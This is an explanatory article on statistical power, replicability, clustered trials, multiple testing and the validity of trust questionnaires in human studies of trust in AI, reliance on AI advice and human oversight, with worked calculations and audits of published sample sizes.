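# Statistical power and replicability in human studies of trust in AI and oversight of AI

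## Trust, reliance and the statistics needed to judge these studies

Human studies of trust in AI examine what people say about an AI system's output and what they do with it, especially when it is wrong. Most are experiments in which volunteers, often paid and recruited online, make decisions with an AI system's advice. Researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI) run similar experiments with robots. The results matter to anyone deciding how a person should supervise an AI system. Many of the studies are small, though, and simple arithmetic shows how small studies mislead.

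### The usual experiment

In the usual set-up, a participant answers a question alone, sees an AI system's answer, and then keeps or changes their own. After a series of these questions, the participant fills in a questionnaire about how much they trust the system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AI systems at once, gave each person 50 prediction tasks of this kind and a survey at the end. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which recorded an answer both before and after the advice.

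The questionnaire measures *trust*, a person's stated willingness to depend on a system. How well it does so is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is named after. The answers show *reliance*, which is what a person does with the system's output, such as accepting it or changing an answer because of it. The two can differ, since a person may distrust a system and still have to use it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a decision-maker picks the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the human one. The condition is needed because when the two recommendations agree, the final choice does not show which one the person followed.

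*Overreliance* means accepting AI output that is wrong. Medical and aviation studies often call it automation bias. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

Researchers disagree about how to count overreliance. Suppose a participant's first answer is wrong, the AI gives the same wrong answer, and the participant sticks with it. One common scoring method counts this as overreliance. A scheme from 2023 leaves the case out because the participant would probably have been wrong anyway. It scores only cases where the participant and the AI first disagree, measuring how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right, and how often they keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each approach, so "overreliance" can mean different things in different papers.

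Final accuracy is a poor substitute for either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Participants gave no answer before seeing the AI's advice, which was right on 75% of listings, so anyone who accepted all of it would have scored 75%. Participants scored between 62% and 67%, depending on how much of the AI's reasoning they saw, so a display could raise scores just by leading people to accept more advice. That is roughly what happened. Between the plainest display and the richest, acceptance of correct advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while rejection of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. The fall was measured on only four trials per person and may be due to chance, but nothing suggests that people got better at spotting errors.

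*Oversight* means that a person checks an AI system's output or actions and can correct or reject them. Designers of oversight most need to know the rejection rate for wrong advice. If the person rejects 35% of wrong outputs, the other 65% go through with human approval. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a paper on AI explanations, calls it "arguably naive" to believe that someone is performing meaningful oversight when the explanations have induced blind trust. To learn whether a display helps or hurts, a designer has to compare groups of participants, and their results can differ by chance as well as because of the display.

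### A study with 20 people per group

Take an experiment in which 20 people see AI advice with an explanation and 20 others see it without one. Everyone then rates their trust. Suppose the explanation really raises trust, but only modestly.

An *effect size* expresses how much two groups differ. The one used here is Cohen's d, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation within groups. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, then d = 0.25 means a difference of 0.3 points. A result is *statistically significant* if data at least this extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no true difference. *Statistical power* is the probability that a study finds a significant result when an effect of a stated size exists. *Have I Got the Power?* (Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial for human-robot interaction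 researchers, gives 80% as the accepted minimum for power.

With a true effect of d = 0.25, the calculation runs as follows.

1. If the team could rerun the study many times, its estimates of d would scatter around 0.25. The standard error, which measures that scatter, is about √(2/n) for n people per group. For n = 20 it is √0.1, or 0.32.
2. Significance requires an estimate about two standard errors from zero (2.02, to be exact, with 40 people). That puts the bar at 0.64. An estimate equal to the truth would fail.
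3. The truth lies 0.25/0.32 = 0.79 standard errors above zero. To clear the bar, the estimate has to land about 1.2 standard errors too high by luck. This happens in about 12% of runs, so the power is 12%.
4. The runs that clear it have estimates of 0.64 and up, averaging roughly d = 0.8. That is three times the truth. About one significant result in forty even points the wrong way.

*Effect-size inflation* is the tendency of significant results from low-powered studies to overstate the true effect. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the factor of overstatement, three in this case, the exaggeration ratio. They also give a rule for choosing a sample size, which is that power reaches 80% when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. For d = 0.25, the standard error must then be 0.25/2.8 = 0.089. Solving √(2/n) = 0.089 gives about 250 people per group, or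 500 in all.

The same steps for sample sizes in between, always with a true effect of 0.25:

| People per group | Power | Smallest significant estimate | Average significant estimate | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 0.64 | about 0.8 | 3 times |
| 50 | 24% | 0.40 | about 0.5 | 2 times |
| 100 | 42% | 0.28 | about 0.4 | 1.5 times |
| 250 | 80% | 0.18 | about 0.3 | 1.1 times |

A published example gives similar results. In *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis*, Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues (2020) repeatedly simulated a study with a true effect of 0.20 and 33 people per group. Power was 13%, and the significant estimates overstated the true effect by a factor of 3.11 on average.

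The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Bartlett and colleagues give 64 per group for d = 0.5, which implies 256 per group for d = 0.25, consistent with the figure above. With only 30 per group, the old rule of thumb, a study has slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting d = 0.5 and about a 16% chance of detecting d = 0.25.

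Most planning goes wrong in guessing the true effect, which nobody knows in advance. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, proposes d = 0.4 as a default for psychology, which requires 100 people per group, and warns that even this effect size is too high for some questions. Researchers may be tempted to copy the effect from an earlier paper instead. Suppose a second team reads about the study with 20 per group, uses its d = 0.8 to plan for 80% power, and calculates that it needs about 25 people per group. Despite this power analysis, the team's real power is only about 14%, because the true effect is smaller than 0.8.

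This kind of inflation depends on selective publication. If every run of the small study were published, the average estimate would be about right. But journals and authors prefer significant results, so the 12% of runs that are significant get published and most of the rest do not.

*Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool* (2025), a post on the methodologist Daniel Lakens's blog, criticizes the exaggeration ratio. It points out that Gelman has since described these calculations as having "rhetorical value" and would not use them in practice, although the 2014 article recommended them forcefully. The criticism is partly fair, because the ratio depends entirely on the assumed true effect. Dividing a published d = 0.8 by an exaggeration ratio of three therefore does not measure the true effect. The ratio still gives a good reason to distrust a large effect from a small study.

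### What a repeat of the study would show

A *direct replication* repeats the original method as closely as possible with new participants. A *conceptual replication* tests the same claim with a different method, system or setting. If a direct replication fails, the original result may have been a fluke, or the replication may have been too small to detect a real effect. In the worked case, a replication with 20 people per group would miss the real effect 88% of the time.

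A significant result is weaker evidence that a study will replicate than people tend to assume. Brysbaert notes that a result just under the 5% threshold has only about a 50% chance of being significant again in an identical study. If the true effect equals the original estimate, and that estimate was right at the threshold, the next estimate is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it. If luck inflated the original estimate, the chance of a second significant result is lower.

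*Crisis Ahead?* (2022), a review of replicability in human-robot interaction user studies, cites a large collaboration that replicated only 39 of 100 published psychology effects. The replication effects averaged about half the size of the originals. Low power explains part of such a drop. Another part may be *heterogeneity*, variation in the true effect from study to study. For example, an AI's explanation may raise trust among students judging house prices but not among radiologists, so a conceptual replication with radiologists can fail even if the original finding was correct.

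### Fifty answers from one person

Experiments with AI advice usually collect many answers from each participant. If 20 people each answer 50 questions, the study has 1,000 answers, but they are not independent, because answers from the same person resemble one another. Someone inclined to follow the AI's advice will do so on question after question, so after the first dozen answers, the rest add little information about people in general.

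The within-person correlation, ρ, measures the resemblance. It is the share of the total variance in answers that comes from stable differences between people. At ρ = 0 the answers are as good as independent. At ρ = 1 each person gives the same response every time, and 50 answers are worth one. For N people with m trials each, the effective number of observations is

Nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 20 people, 50 trials and ρ = 0.1, this gives 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.1) = 1,000 / 5.9, or about 170. Extra trials hardly help from there. However many the researchers add, the effective number never exceeds N/ρ, which here is 200. Collecting the same 1,000 answers from 200 people with five trials each would give about 714. (These are effective *answers*, so the 170 cannot stand in for "people per group" in the table above, which treats each person as one rating.)

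An analyst who treats the 1,000 correlated observations as independent gets a standard error that is too small by a factor of √5.9, or about 2.4. A test that should produce false positives 5% of the time then produces them about 40% of the time.

The formula comes from studies of groups, such as patients who share a doctor. *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?* (Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce, 2004) works through a trial with four doctors and 32 patients each. A correlation of 0.017 between patients of the same doctor reduced the effective sample from 128 patients to 84, and power from 80% to 61%. Regaining 80% power would have taken nearly 320 patients with four doctors, but only 160 with 16 doctors. The formula also applies when the group is one person measured repeatedly. *The Kids FACE FEARS Pragmatic Randomized Trial*, a study of therapy for childhood anxiety, applied it to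 four assessments per child.

Careful AI studies account for the fact that trials from the same person are not independent. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) had 206 usable trials from 27 people for one side analysis, and treated the trials as clustered by person. The analysis tested whether the link between people's confidence in their first answer and their adoption of the AI's answer differed between two kinds of AI support. The estimated odds ratio was 0.94, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 1.59, which is compatible with a sizeable difference in either direction. The simplest safeguard is to compute one average score per person and compare those averages. McNabb and Murayama (2021), in *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience*, show that when everyone completes the same number of trials, this is mathematically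 equivalent to the more complex multilevel models that statisticians usually recommend.

The value ρ = 0.1 is only an assumption, and real values vary. Mishra and colleagues had 3,840 trials but calculated their smallest detectable effect, 3.7 percentage points of accuracy, from a sample size of 240 people. In their data, the variation between people was practically zero, while car listings varied a great deal in difficulty. The questions in an experiment are also a sample, so a finding from a handful of questions may hold only for those questions. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, point out that most power formulas do not cover designs that sample both people and materials.

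All of this applies when conditions differ between people, so that one group gets explanations and another does not. If each person sees every condition, people serve as their own comparison and stable differences between them cancel out. The saving can be large: for d = 0.4, Brysbaert gives 52 people in total where separate groups would take 200. What limits precision in this design is how much the *effect* varies from person to person. An explanation may make one participant more trusting and another more suspicious. If the effect has standard deviation τ across people, single answers have noise σ, and each of N people splits m trials evenly between two conditions, the variance of the estimated effect is

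(τ² + 4σ²/m) / N.

More trials shrink only the part of the standard error that depends on σ. With 20 people, 50 trials each, σ = 1 and τ = 0.3, the standard error is 0.092. Unlimited trials would reduce it to 0.067, and 20 more people would reduce it to 0.065. Adding people therefore helps more than adding trials here too, though for a different reason. Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power*, simulated analyses that ignore variation in the effect, which τ measures here, and found false-positive rates as high as 20% to 50%.

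Trust researchers often cannot put each participant through several conditions, because a person who has just watched an AI system fail will remember the failure in the next condition. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), an experiment with simulated academic advising, assigned each participant to a single condition for this reason.

### Five outcomes and a free hand

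Most of these experiments measure several outcomes. Suppose a team compares people who see an AI's explanation with people who don't, measuring trust, reliance, accuracy, confidence and workload, and the explanation affects none of them. At the usual 5% significance threshold, each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no effect. If the five outcomes are independent, the chance that all five tests find no effect is 0.95⁵ = 0.77, which leaves a 23% chance of at least one false positive. Outcomes from the same people usually correlate, so the true figure tends to be lower, though still above 5%.

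The standard fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Five tests at 1% bring the overall risk back to just under 5%. The correction also reduces power, which in the study with 250 people per group would drop from 80% to a little under 60% for any one outcome.

Corrections for multiple testing only work if readers know how many tests were run, and often they don't. A researcher can drop participants who answered too fast, or split the sample by age, and choose which analysis to report after seeing which one gave a significant result. Brysbaert cites a well-known demonstration that this freedom can raise the false-positive rate from 5% to more than 30%. The researcher need not be dishonest, since each choice looks reasonable at the time. *Crisis Ahead?* also describes the habit of presenting an unexpected finding as though the study had been designed to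 test it.

The choice of exclusion rule can matter a great deal. In the second study of *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), the researchers excluded 209 of 551 participants, 196 of whom had failed an attention check. Of those 196, 130 were in the group that worked without AI support. The researchers disclosed this and suggested that people in that group had overlooked instructions in the text. Removing so many people from one condition can undo the balance that random assignment created, and under a laxer rule, the study would have compared a different set of people.

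The main remedy is *preregistration*, in which researchers deposit a public, dated record of their hypotheses and planned analyses before seeing the data. They can still run other analyses afterwards, but readers can tell which ones were planned. Preregistration does not fix a sample that is too small or a questionnaire that measures the wrong thing.

Mishra and colleagues show why the registration date matters. They predicted that explanations would raise the rate of correct decisions, registered one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction, and got p = .025. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about .05, right at the 5% threshold. If they had chosen the one-sided test after seeing the data, a sceptic could fairly have dismissed the result. They also predicted a gain from showing separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications.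 The estimated gain was 2.2 percentage points, with p = .074. They reported the hypothesis as unsupported but did not claim that the gain was zero, because their design could reliably detect only differences of 3.7 points or more.

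## How many participants published studies use

A study needs about 250 people per group to reliably detect an effect of d = 0.25. The typical published experiment with robots has between 20 and 40 people in total, and few research teams report how they chose that number. Online experiments on AI advice are larger, but they often split participants among several conditions.

### Robot experiments

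*Crisis Ahead?*, by Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara, takes its figures from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies on one question. The three searched the Scopus database for meta-analyses of robot user studies from the preceding two years, found eight, and added one that was in press. Each covered between 20 and 81 studies, and a median sample size was available for four of them.

The table below gives those medians and the power of a study of each size. By the statistician Jacob Cohen's widely used labels, d = 0.2 is a small effect and d = 0.5 is a medium one. The last column assumes that each person sees both conditions and that a person's two ratings correlate at 0.5.

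| Topic of the meta-analysis | Studies | Median sample | Power for d = 0.2, two groups | Power for d = 0.5, two groups | Power for d = 0.5, everyone sees both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unease at nearly human robots | 49 | 21 | 7% | 19% | 59% |
| Robot design at work | 81 | 22 | 7% | 20% | 61% |
| Children's trust in robots | 20 | 29 | 8% | 25% | 74% |
| Personal space around robots | 27 | 37 | 9% | 32% | 84% |

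If participants are split into two groups, a study of median size has at most a one-in-three chance of detecting a medium effect and less than a one-in-ten chance of detecting a small one. Power is much higher when every participant sees both conditions, but for a small effect it is still only 14% to 22%. A fifth meta-analysis, on robot-assisted cognitive training, gave no median, but about three-quarters of its studies had fewer than 20 participants.

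These figures are second-hand, and Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara, who wrote or co-wrote two of the nine meta-analyses, call their estimate preliminary. An earlier count, taken directly from the papers, is consistent with them. In *From Characterising Three Years of HRI to Methodology and Reporting Recommendations*, Baxter, Kennedy and colleagues reviewed all 101 full papers from the field's main conference between 2013 and 2015. Of these, 96 included a study with people, and most conditions had fewer than 20 participants. A study with 20 participants per group has about a one-in-three chance of detecting a medium effect.

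Mean sample sizes are higher than medians because a few large studies pull them up. *A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020) found a mean sample of 60 participants across 84 studies, with a standard deviation of 75. Because sample sizes can't be negative, a standard deviation larger than the mean implies many small studies and a few large ones.

### How often researchers plan their sample

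Bartlett and colleagues looked for power analyses in the proceedings of two robotics conferences, HRI 2020 and RO-MAN 2019. Each had 34 papers that compared at least two conditions using human participants. Five of the HRI papers reported a power analysis and none of the RO-MAN papers did, which makes 5 of 68. Two of those five calculated power only after the study was over. The other three papers, one of which contained three studies, set a target beforehand:

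| Study | People recruited | People required | Recruited as a share of required |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | 49 | under 250 | unclear |
| Second paper, first study | 47 | 32 | 147% |
| Second paper, second study | 51 | 32 | 159% |
| Second paper, third study | 72 | 32 | 225% |
| Third paper | 99 | 73 | 136% |

Four of the five studies recruited more people than planned. The first seems to have fallen far short, although its vague target makes it hard to be sure. Whether the target of 32 is adequate depends heavily on the design. It is about right for a medium effect if every participant sees both conditions, but with two separate groups, the true effect would have to be about d = 1 to give the study 80% power.

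A study that does not report a power analysis may still have had a large enough sample, but readers have no way to tell whether "no significant difference" means that the difference is small or that the study could not have found it. Bartlett and colleagues accept small studies where suitable participants are scarce, for example among very old people, as long as the researchers report the power and word their conclusions to match.

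Human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines such as aircraft and cars, is no better documented. In *Sample Size Justifications and Open Science Practices in Human Factors (2020–2024)*, Moussaoui, Marra-Dotts and colleagues (2025) checked every article from five years of the journal *Human Factors* for an explanation of the sample size, preregistration, and shared data, code and materials. Most articles mentioned none of these. A companion audit, *The Prevalence of Replication Studies in Human Factors (2020-2024)* (2025), coded 550 studies from the journal over the same years.

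Researchers in human-computer interaction plan their sample sizes about as rarely. Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Small, Medium, Large?*, cite a count of 5 power analyses in 519 experimental papers at CHI, the field's largest conference. Power analyses are slightly more common in research on security software. *HotSoS 25 Presentation* (Behavioural Security and Privacy Group, 2025) reports them in 8 of 74 quantitative papers from 2020 and 2021. In an earlier audit of security studies with software developers, 20 studies gave enough detail to calculate their power. None could reliably detect a small effect, and 11 could not reliably detect even a large one.

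### Larger samples online

Ortloff and colleagues also measured sample sizes in CHI studies. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract statistics from all 1,692 quantitative papers from 2019 to 2023, and kept the 599 that reported an effect size they could convert to a common scale. The median sample was 50 people for comparisons between groups and 28.5 for designs in which each person sees every condition. A study with 50 people in two groups has 41% power to detect a medium effect and 11% power to detect a small one.

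The median number of participants varies greatly by topic. Between-group studies of virtual reality had a median of 32 and those of augmented reality 24. Security and privacy studies had a median of 244 and studies of online collaboration 195. Differences in cost per participant probably explain much of this gap, since each participant in a virtual or augmented reality study has to come in and put on a headset.

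The medians are approximate, because when the researchers checked 25 papers by hand, the model had recorded the right number of participants for only 49 of the 64 relevant tests it found. The 599 papers are also a selected group, because nearly two-thirds of the quantitative papers reported no usable effect size. Within this group, smaller studies tended to report larger effects, with a correlation of −0.29 between sample size and effect size for comparisons between groups. Effect-size inflation would produce that pattern, as would reporting effect sizes only for significant results, which Ortloff and colleagues suspect some researchers did.

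Experiments on AI advice are mostly among the larger studies, because researchers can run the whole task on a web page. None of these audits counts them separately, but the used-car experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues had 240 participants, and the second study of concept bottleneck models started with 551. Totals like these can make a study seem more powerful than it is when participants are split among several conditions. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* had 157 participants in six conditions, or about 26 in each, so a comparison of any two conditions had roughly the power of a median CHI study.

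Readers can seldom recheck a study's numbers. *Open Science Practices by Early Career HCI Researchers* (2024) cites a finding that 7% of papers at CHI 2022 shared raw data and 17% shared processed data. For *On the Computational Reproducibility of Human-Computer Interaction* (2026), researchers reran the analyses of all CHI papers that had shared both study data and analysis code, and could fully reproduce 49% of the papers. Reproducing a result here means getting the same numbers from the same data, which is much easier than finding the effect again in new people. A partial failure may be trivial, such as a missing file, so the figure does not mean that half of the conclusions are wrong.

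### Medium by default

Researchers who do calculate a sample size often assume a medium effect. Many use G*Power, a free program in which the user enters the expected effect. For comparisons of several group averages, the program uses Cohen's f, which is half of d when there are two equal groups. A medium effect is f = 0.25, which is also the program's default.

Studies repeatedly assume an effect size of 0.25. *Exploring Immersive Social-Physical Interaction with Virtual Characters through Coordinated Robotic Encountered-Type Contact* (2025), an experiment on being touched by a robot in virtual reality, assumed f = 0.25 and arrived at 54 participants. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) assumed an effect of 0.25 and reported 96% power with 38 participants. Neither sample-size calculation includes a reason for expecting an effect of that size.

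Some researchers confuse the effect size scales d and f. *3D Virtual Reality vs. 2D Desktop Registration User Interface Comparison* (2021) raised the default f to 0.3 and called this reasonably conservative because 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Those labels apply to d, and an f of 0.3 equals a d of 0.6, so the paper assumed a larger than medium effect.

A medium f can also be a far larger effect than the word "medium" suggests. The advising experiment in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* tested whether the way an AI system corrects a human advisor's mistake changes how much trust the advisor loses. Such an effect is an interaction, meaning a difference between two differences. The researchers assumed a medium effect (f = 0.25) in their power analysis, which gave a required sample of 158 people, and they analysed data from 157.

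That study included two kinds of AI support, one that the advisor consults and one that monitors automatically. For f to equal 0.25, the loss of trust after a mistake must differ between them by one standard deviation, as it would if a mistake lowered trust in the advisor by one standard deviation under one kind and not at all under the other. If the second kind instead halved the loss, f would be 0.125, and detecting it would take about 500 people. The study had 109 in the conditions with AI support. It found no significant interaction, and the researchers rightly say that they cannot rule out smaller interactions. The study therefore does not show that the form of AI correction makes no difference to trust.

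*Crisis Ahead?* traces the habit of assuming a medium effect to a lack of theory. Researchers who can't predict how strongly an explanation or an apology should affect people use a conventional number instead. Looking up typical effects in the field is of limited help, because published effects are inflated. Ortloff and colleagues, who compiled a list of typical effects for CHI, advise researchers who use it to allow some margin for this inflation.

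Researchers can instead base the sample size on the smallest effect that would matter in practice. Suppose people reject 35% of an AI system's wrong answers, and a new display would be worth adopting if it raised that to at least 45%. If each person faces one wrong answer, a team needs about 375 people per group for 80% power to detect that improvement. The team has to judge how much improvement is worth having, but it doesn't have to guess the display's actual effect.

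### Small by precedent

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, justified their sample size with both a power calculation and the sizes of earlier studies. Participants worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. They rated their trust after the robot succeeded, after it then failed, and after it showed a sad face and apologised. Assuming an effect size of f = 0.25, the team calculated that it needed about 25 people and planned for 30. It also cited earlier studies with 26, 24 and 28 participants, the first of which was a well-known experiment on following a robot in an emergency evacuation.

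Earlier studies are poor evidence that a small sample is enough, because readers mostly see the ones that found significant results. If journals mainly publish the small studies that happened to reach significance, the next team will find many papers in which 40 participants seemed to be enough.

The robot study was probably large enough for its main question. Each person rated trust repeatedly, and the changes were big. On a 100-point scale, average trust fell from 76.5 to 57.0 when the robot first failed and rose to 65.6 after it apologised. Every participant received the apology, so it is unknown how much trust would have returned without it. The study's comparisons between smaller groups are less reliable. The team split the 30 people into age groups of 12, 8 and 10, and suggested that younger users may need richer or more frequent apologies. A comparison of any two of those groups has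 at most about 20% power to detect a medium difference. The team also compared the five participants most favourable to robots with the five least favourable. The researchers call the age patterns descriptive, and these patterns are best treated as ideas to test.

*A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) openly justifies its small samples as comparable to those in the literature. It also reports simulations of the experiment with 25 people, which clearly supported one of its hypotheses only 41% of the time, though the figure for another measure was 90%.

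*A Change of Scenery* (2024), a virtual-reality study of conflict between people who are close to each other, followed "standard practices in HCI" without a prior power analysis, because no similar work existed from which to estimate an expected effect. The researchers later calculated that their sample had 80% power only for effects of about d = 1.15. Their significant effects were larger than 1.0, which they took as a sign that the results were robust and the study relatively well powered. But in a study that size, an estimate has to reach roughly d = 0.8 to be significant, so any significant effect would have looked large even if the true effect was modest.

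### Students and crowdworkers

A large enough sample can still be drawn from the wrong population. Among studies that reported ages and did not involve children or elderly people, Baxter and colleagues found that 87% used university populations. Another 18 papers did not report participants' ages. Of the 84 studies of personality and robots, 27 did not report participants' nationality.

Studies often use students in place of quite different people. The construction study by Naderi and colleagues recruited 30 Virginia Tech students, 16 of them doctoral students. They built a wall of foam blocks in a laboratory, where a robot's mistake had no consequences for them. Their trust may well fall and recover in the same order as a bricklayer's, but there is little reason to expect it to change by the same amounts.

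Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks on websites such as Prolific, vary more in age and background. Hoffman and Zhao (2020), in *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction*, point out that crowdworkers are not representative either, since they have chosen to sign up. In studies of oversight, crowdworkers checking an AI system's output also usually have no training in the task and no responsibility for the result.

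Since the spread of chatbots, researchers also have to consider whether a person wrote the answers. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) surveyed people who take part in online research, and 34% said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. This figure is self-reported and covers only written answers, which people are more tempted to delegate than multiple-choice ones. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) described an AI agent that completes surveys on its own and passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. Westwood's result shows that automated answering is possible but does not measure how common it is.

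Attention checks are no longer as reliable as many studies need them to be. The academic-advising experiment excluded participants only for failing these checks, which removed 3 of 160. This is a particular problem for experiments on AI advice, because a participant who asks a second AI system for the answer is no longer choosing between their own judgement and the advice.

Answers that don't depend on the experimental condition also weaken the measured effect. If they make up 20% of the data and do not change the overall spread, a true effect of d = 0.25 shrinks to 0.20, and the number of participants needed per group rises from 250 to about 390. Bad data therefore offsets some of the advantage of recruiting online.

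### Fischer's objection

In their primer for robotics researchers without training in experiments, Hoffman and Zhao base much of their case for larger samples on one calculation. With 15 people per condition and a medium effect, power is 26%, so if people do trust a team's new robot more, the team will fail to show it about three times in four and may abandon a good idea. A significant result from such a small study is also more likely to be a false positive. They calculate that 80% power requires 64 people per condition, or fewer if each person sees both conditions.

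In *Effect confirmed, patient dead*, a published reply, Fischer (2020) doubts that power is the field's biggest concern. She argues that requiring 64 participants per condition nearly rules out studies in real settings, because many workplaces have fewer employees than that and a school class has 20 to 30 children. The requirement pushes researchers back into the laboratory, where the volunteers are mostly students and staff who like new technology. She also argues that many results would not carry over to other people, tasks or settings however large the original sample was, because people interpret a robot's behaviour in context. Her title compares such research to finding a protein that blocks a virus in a dish without checking what it does to the patient.

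When an effect varies between settings, recruiting extra participants in new settings improves the estimate of the average effect more than adding them to the same setting. Suppose a robot's apology raises trust by d = 0.3 on average, but the true effect varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.3. One study with 64 people per group estimates the average with a standard error of about 0.35, mostly because it covers only one setting. Three studies with 20 people per group, each in a different setting, use slightly fewer people in total and together estimate the average with a standard error of about 0.25.

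Her argument is much weaker as a defence of individual small studies. To learn whether an effect depends on context, researchers have to compare contexts, which takes more participants than detecting the effect itself. Suppose the apology has an effect of d = 0.5 in a warehouse and 0.2 in a hospital. With 20 people per group at each site, the chance of detecting the difference is about 10%. With 64 per group it is still only 22%, and 80% power requires around 350 per group, or 1,400 people across the two sites. When two small studies disagree, researchers can't tell from the data whether the cause is context or chance. Fischer cites earlier experiments as evidence that background, setting and framing matter, but any small studies among them have the same problem.

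Variety among small studies is useful only if they share a procedure and a measure and all get published, so that someone can combine the results. Ten care homes with 30 residents each could together provide a sample of 300, which none of them could provide alone. Robotics researchers do not yet work this way. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 86 studies of robots that run on language models and found the research largely exploratory, with widely differing set-ups, methods and measures.

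## Do trust questionnaires measure trust?

A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but the estimate is only about trust if the questionnaire measures trust. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires and that only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measure distrust. By far the most common questionnaire is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, long before chatbots were in wide use. It has several names, including the Trust in Automation Scale and the Trust between People and Automation scale. People's scores differ greatly between a system that works and one that plainly doesn't. Smaller differences are harder to interpret, partly because the 12 items may not all measure the same thing.

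### A scale built from words

Jian, Bisantz and Drury collected words that describe trust and distrust. Participants rated how closely each word related to "trust" and to "distrust", for trust in general, trust between people, and trust between people and automated systems. The two sets of ratings were almost perfectly opposed, with correlations of −0.95 to −0.96, so the researchers concluded that trust and distrust are two ends of one dimension. They then grouped the words by similarity and drew 12 statements from the groups.

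Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system". To get a single score, researchers reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then average all 12.

The word ratings are weak evidence that trust and distrust form a single dimension. They show that people know the two words are opposites, so a word rated close to one is rated far from the other. But a person judging an actual system can feel both, as when a driver has confidence in a car's lane-keeping but is wary of it near roadworks.

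The HRI Scale Database checks how researchers developed a scale against 13 guidelines. According to its *Trust in Automation* entry, the Jian scale meets six of them. The original paper does not define trust and reports no test of reliability or validity. Participants in the development studies rated words, and the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the final statements.

A newer questionnaire by Körber, with a confusingly similar name, scores somewhat better, at 62% in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) entry. Körber defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to a system's actions, but the reviewers judged that the final questions do not capture that definition. The percentages give every guideline equal weight. They describe how researchers developed and reported a scale, so a badly documented scale may still work, though only people's answers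 can show whether it does.

### Two clusters of answers

Factor analysis finds groups of questions whose answers are correlated. If all 12 answers reflected a single attitude, someone who scored high on one question would tend to score high on all the others. Two attitudes would instead produce two clusters of questions, with strong correlations within each cluster and weaker ones between them.

Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, found two clusters of ratings in 503 completed questionnaires from six US Army studies. Ratings of "dependable" and "reliable" correlated at 0.90, and ratings of "deceptive" and "underhanded" at 0.76. Correlations between the clusters were much weaker. For example, reverse-scored ratings of "deceptive" correlated at only 0.36 with ratings of confidence. Many of the questionnaires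 came from the same people, but the clusters also appeared when the researchers kept one questionnaire from each of 91 participants. Spain, Bustamante and Bliss had reached the same conclusion in 2008 with 60 students.

Scharowski and colleagues preregistered a much larger experiment. Each of 1,485 people in the United States watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle. One of the two systems worked well and the other failed. The failing chatbot stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing vehicle seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, they completed the Jian scale with "system" changed to "AI".

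A two-dimensional model fit the answers better than a one-dimensional model, though its fit was not fully satisfactory. On RMSEA, a standard index of misfit where zero is perfect and anything under 0.06 counts as good, the two-dimensional model scored 0.103 and the one-dimensional model 0.157. The two-dimensional model met the usual targets on two other indices.

The trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, much weaker than the −0.95 that Jian, Bisantz and Drury found for words. Even −0.70 overstates the link for most purposes, because it pools ratings of excellent and terrible systems, and nearly everyone rates a terrible system low on trust and high on distrust. The published figures imply a correlation of only about −0.5 among people who watched videos of systems of the same quality.

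The meaning of the two clusters is less certain, because all the distrust statements are worded negatively and all the trust statements positively. Some people pick high numbers regardless of the statement, and others miss that a statement is negative. Both tendencies weaken the correlation between positive and negative statements, and could produce two clusters even if there were only one attitude.

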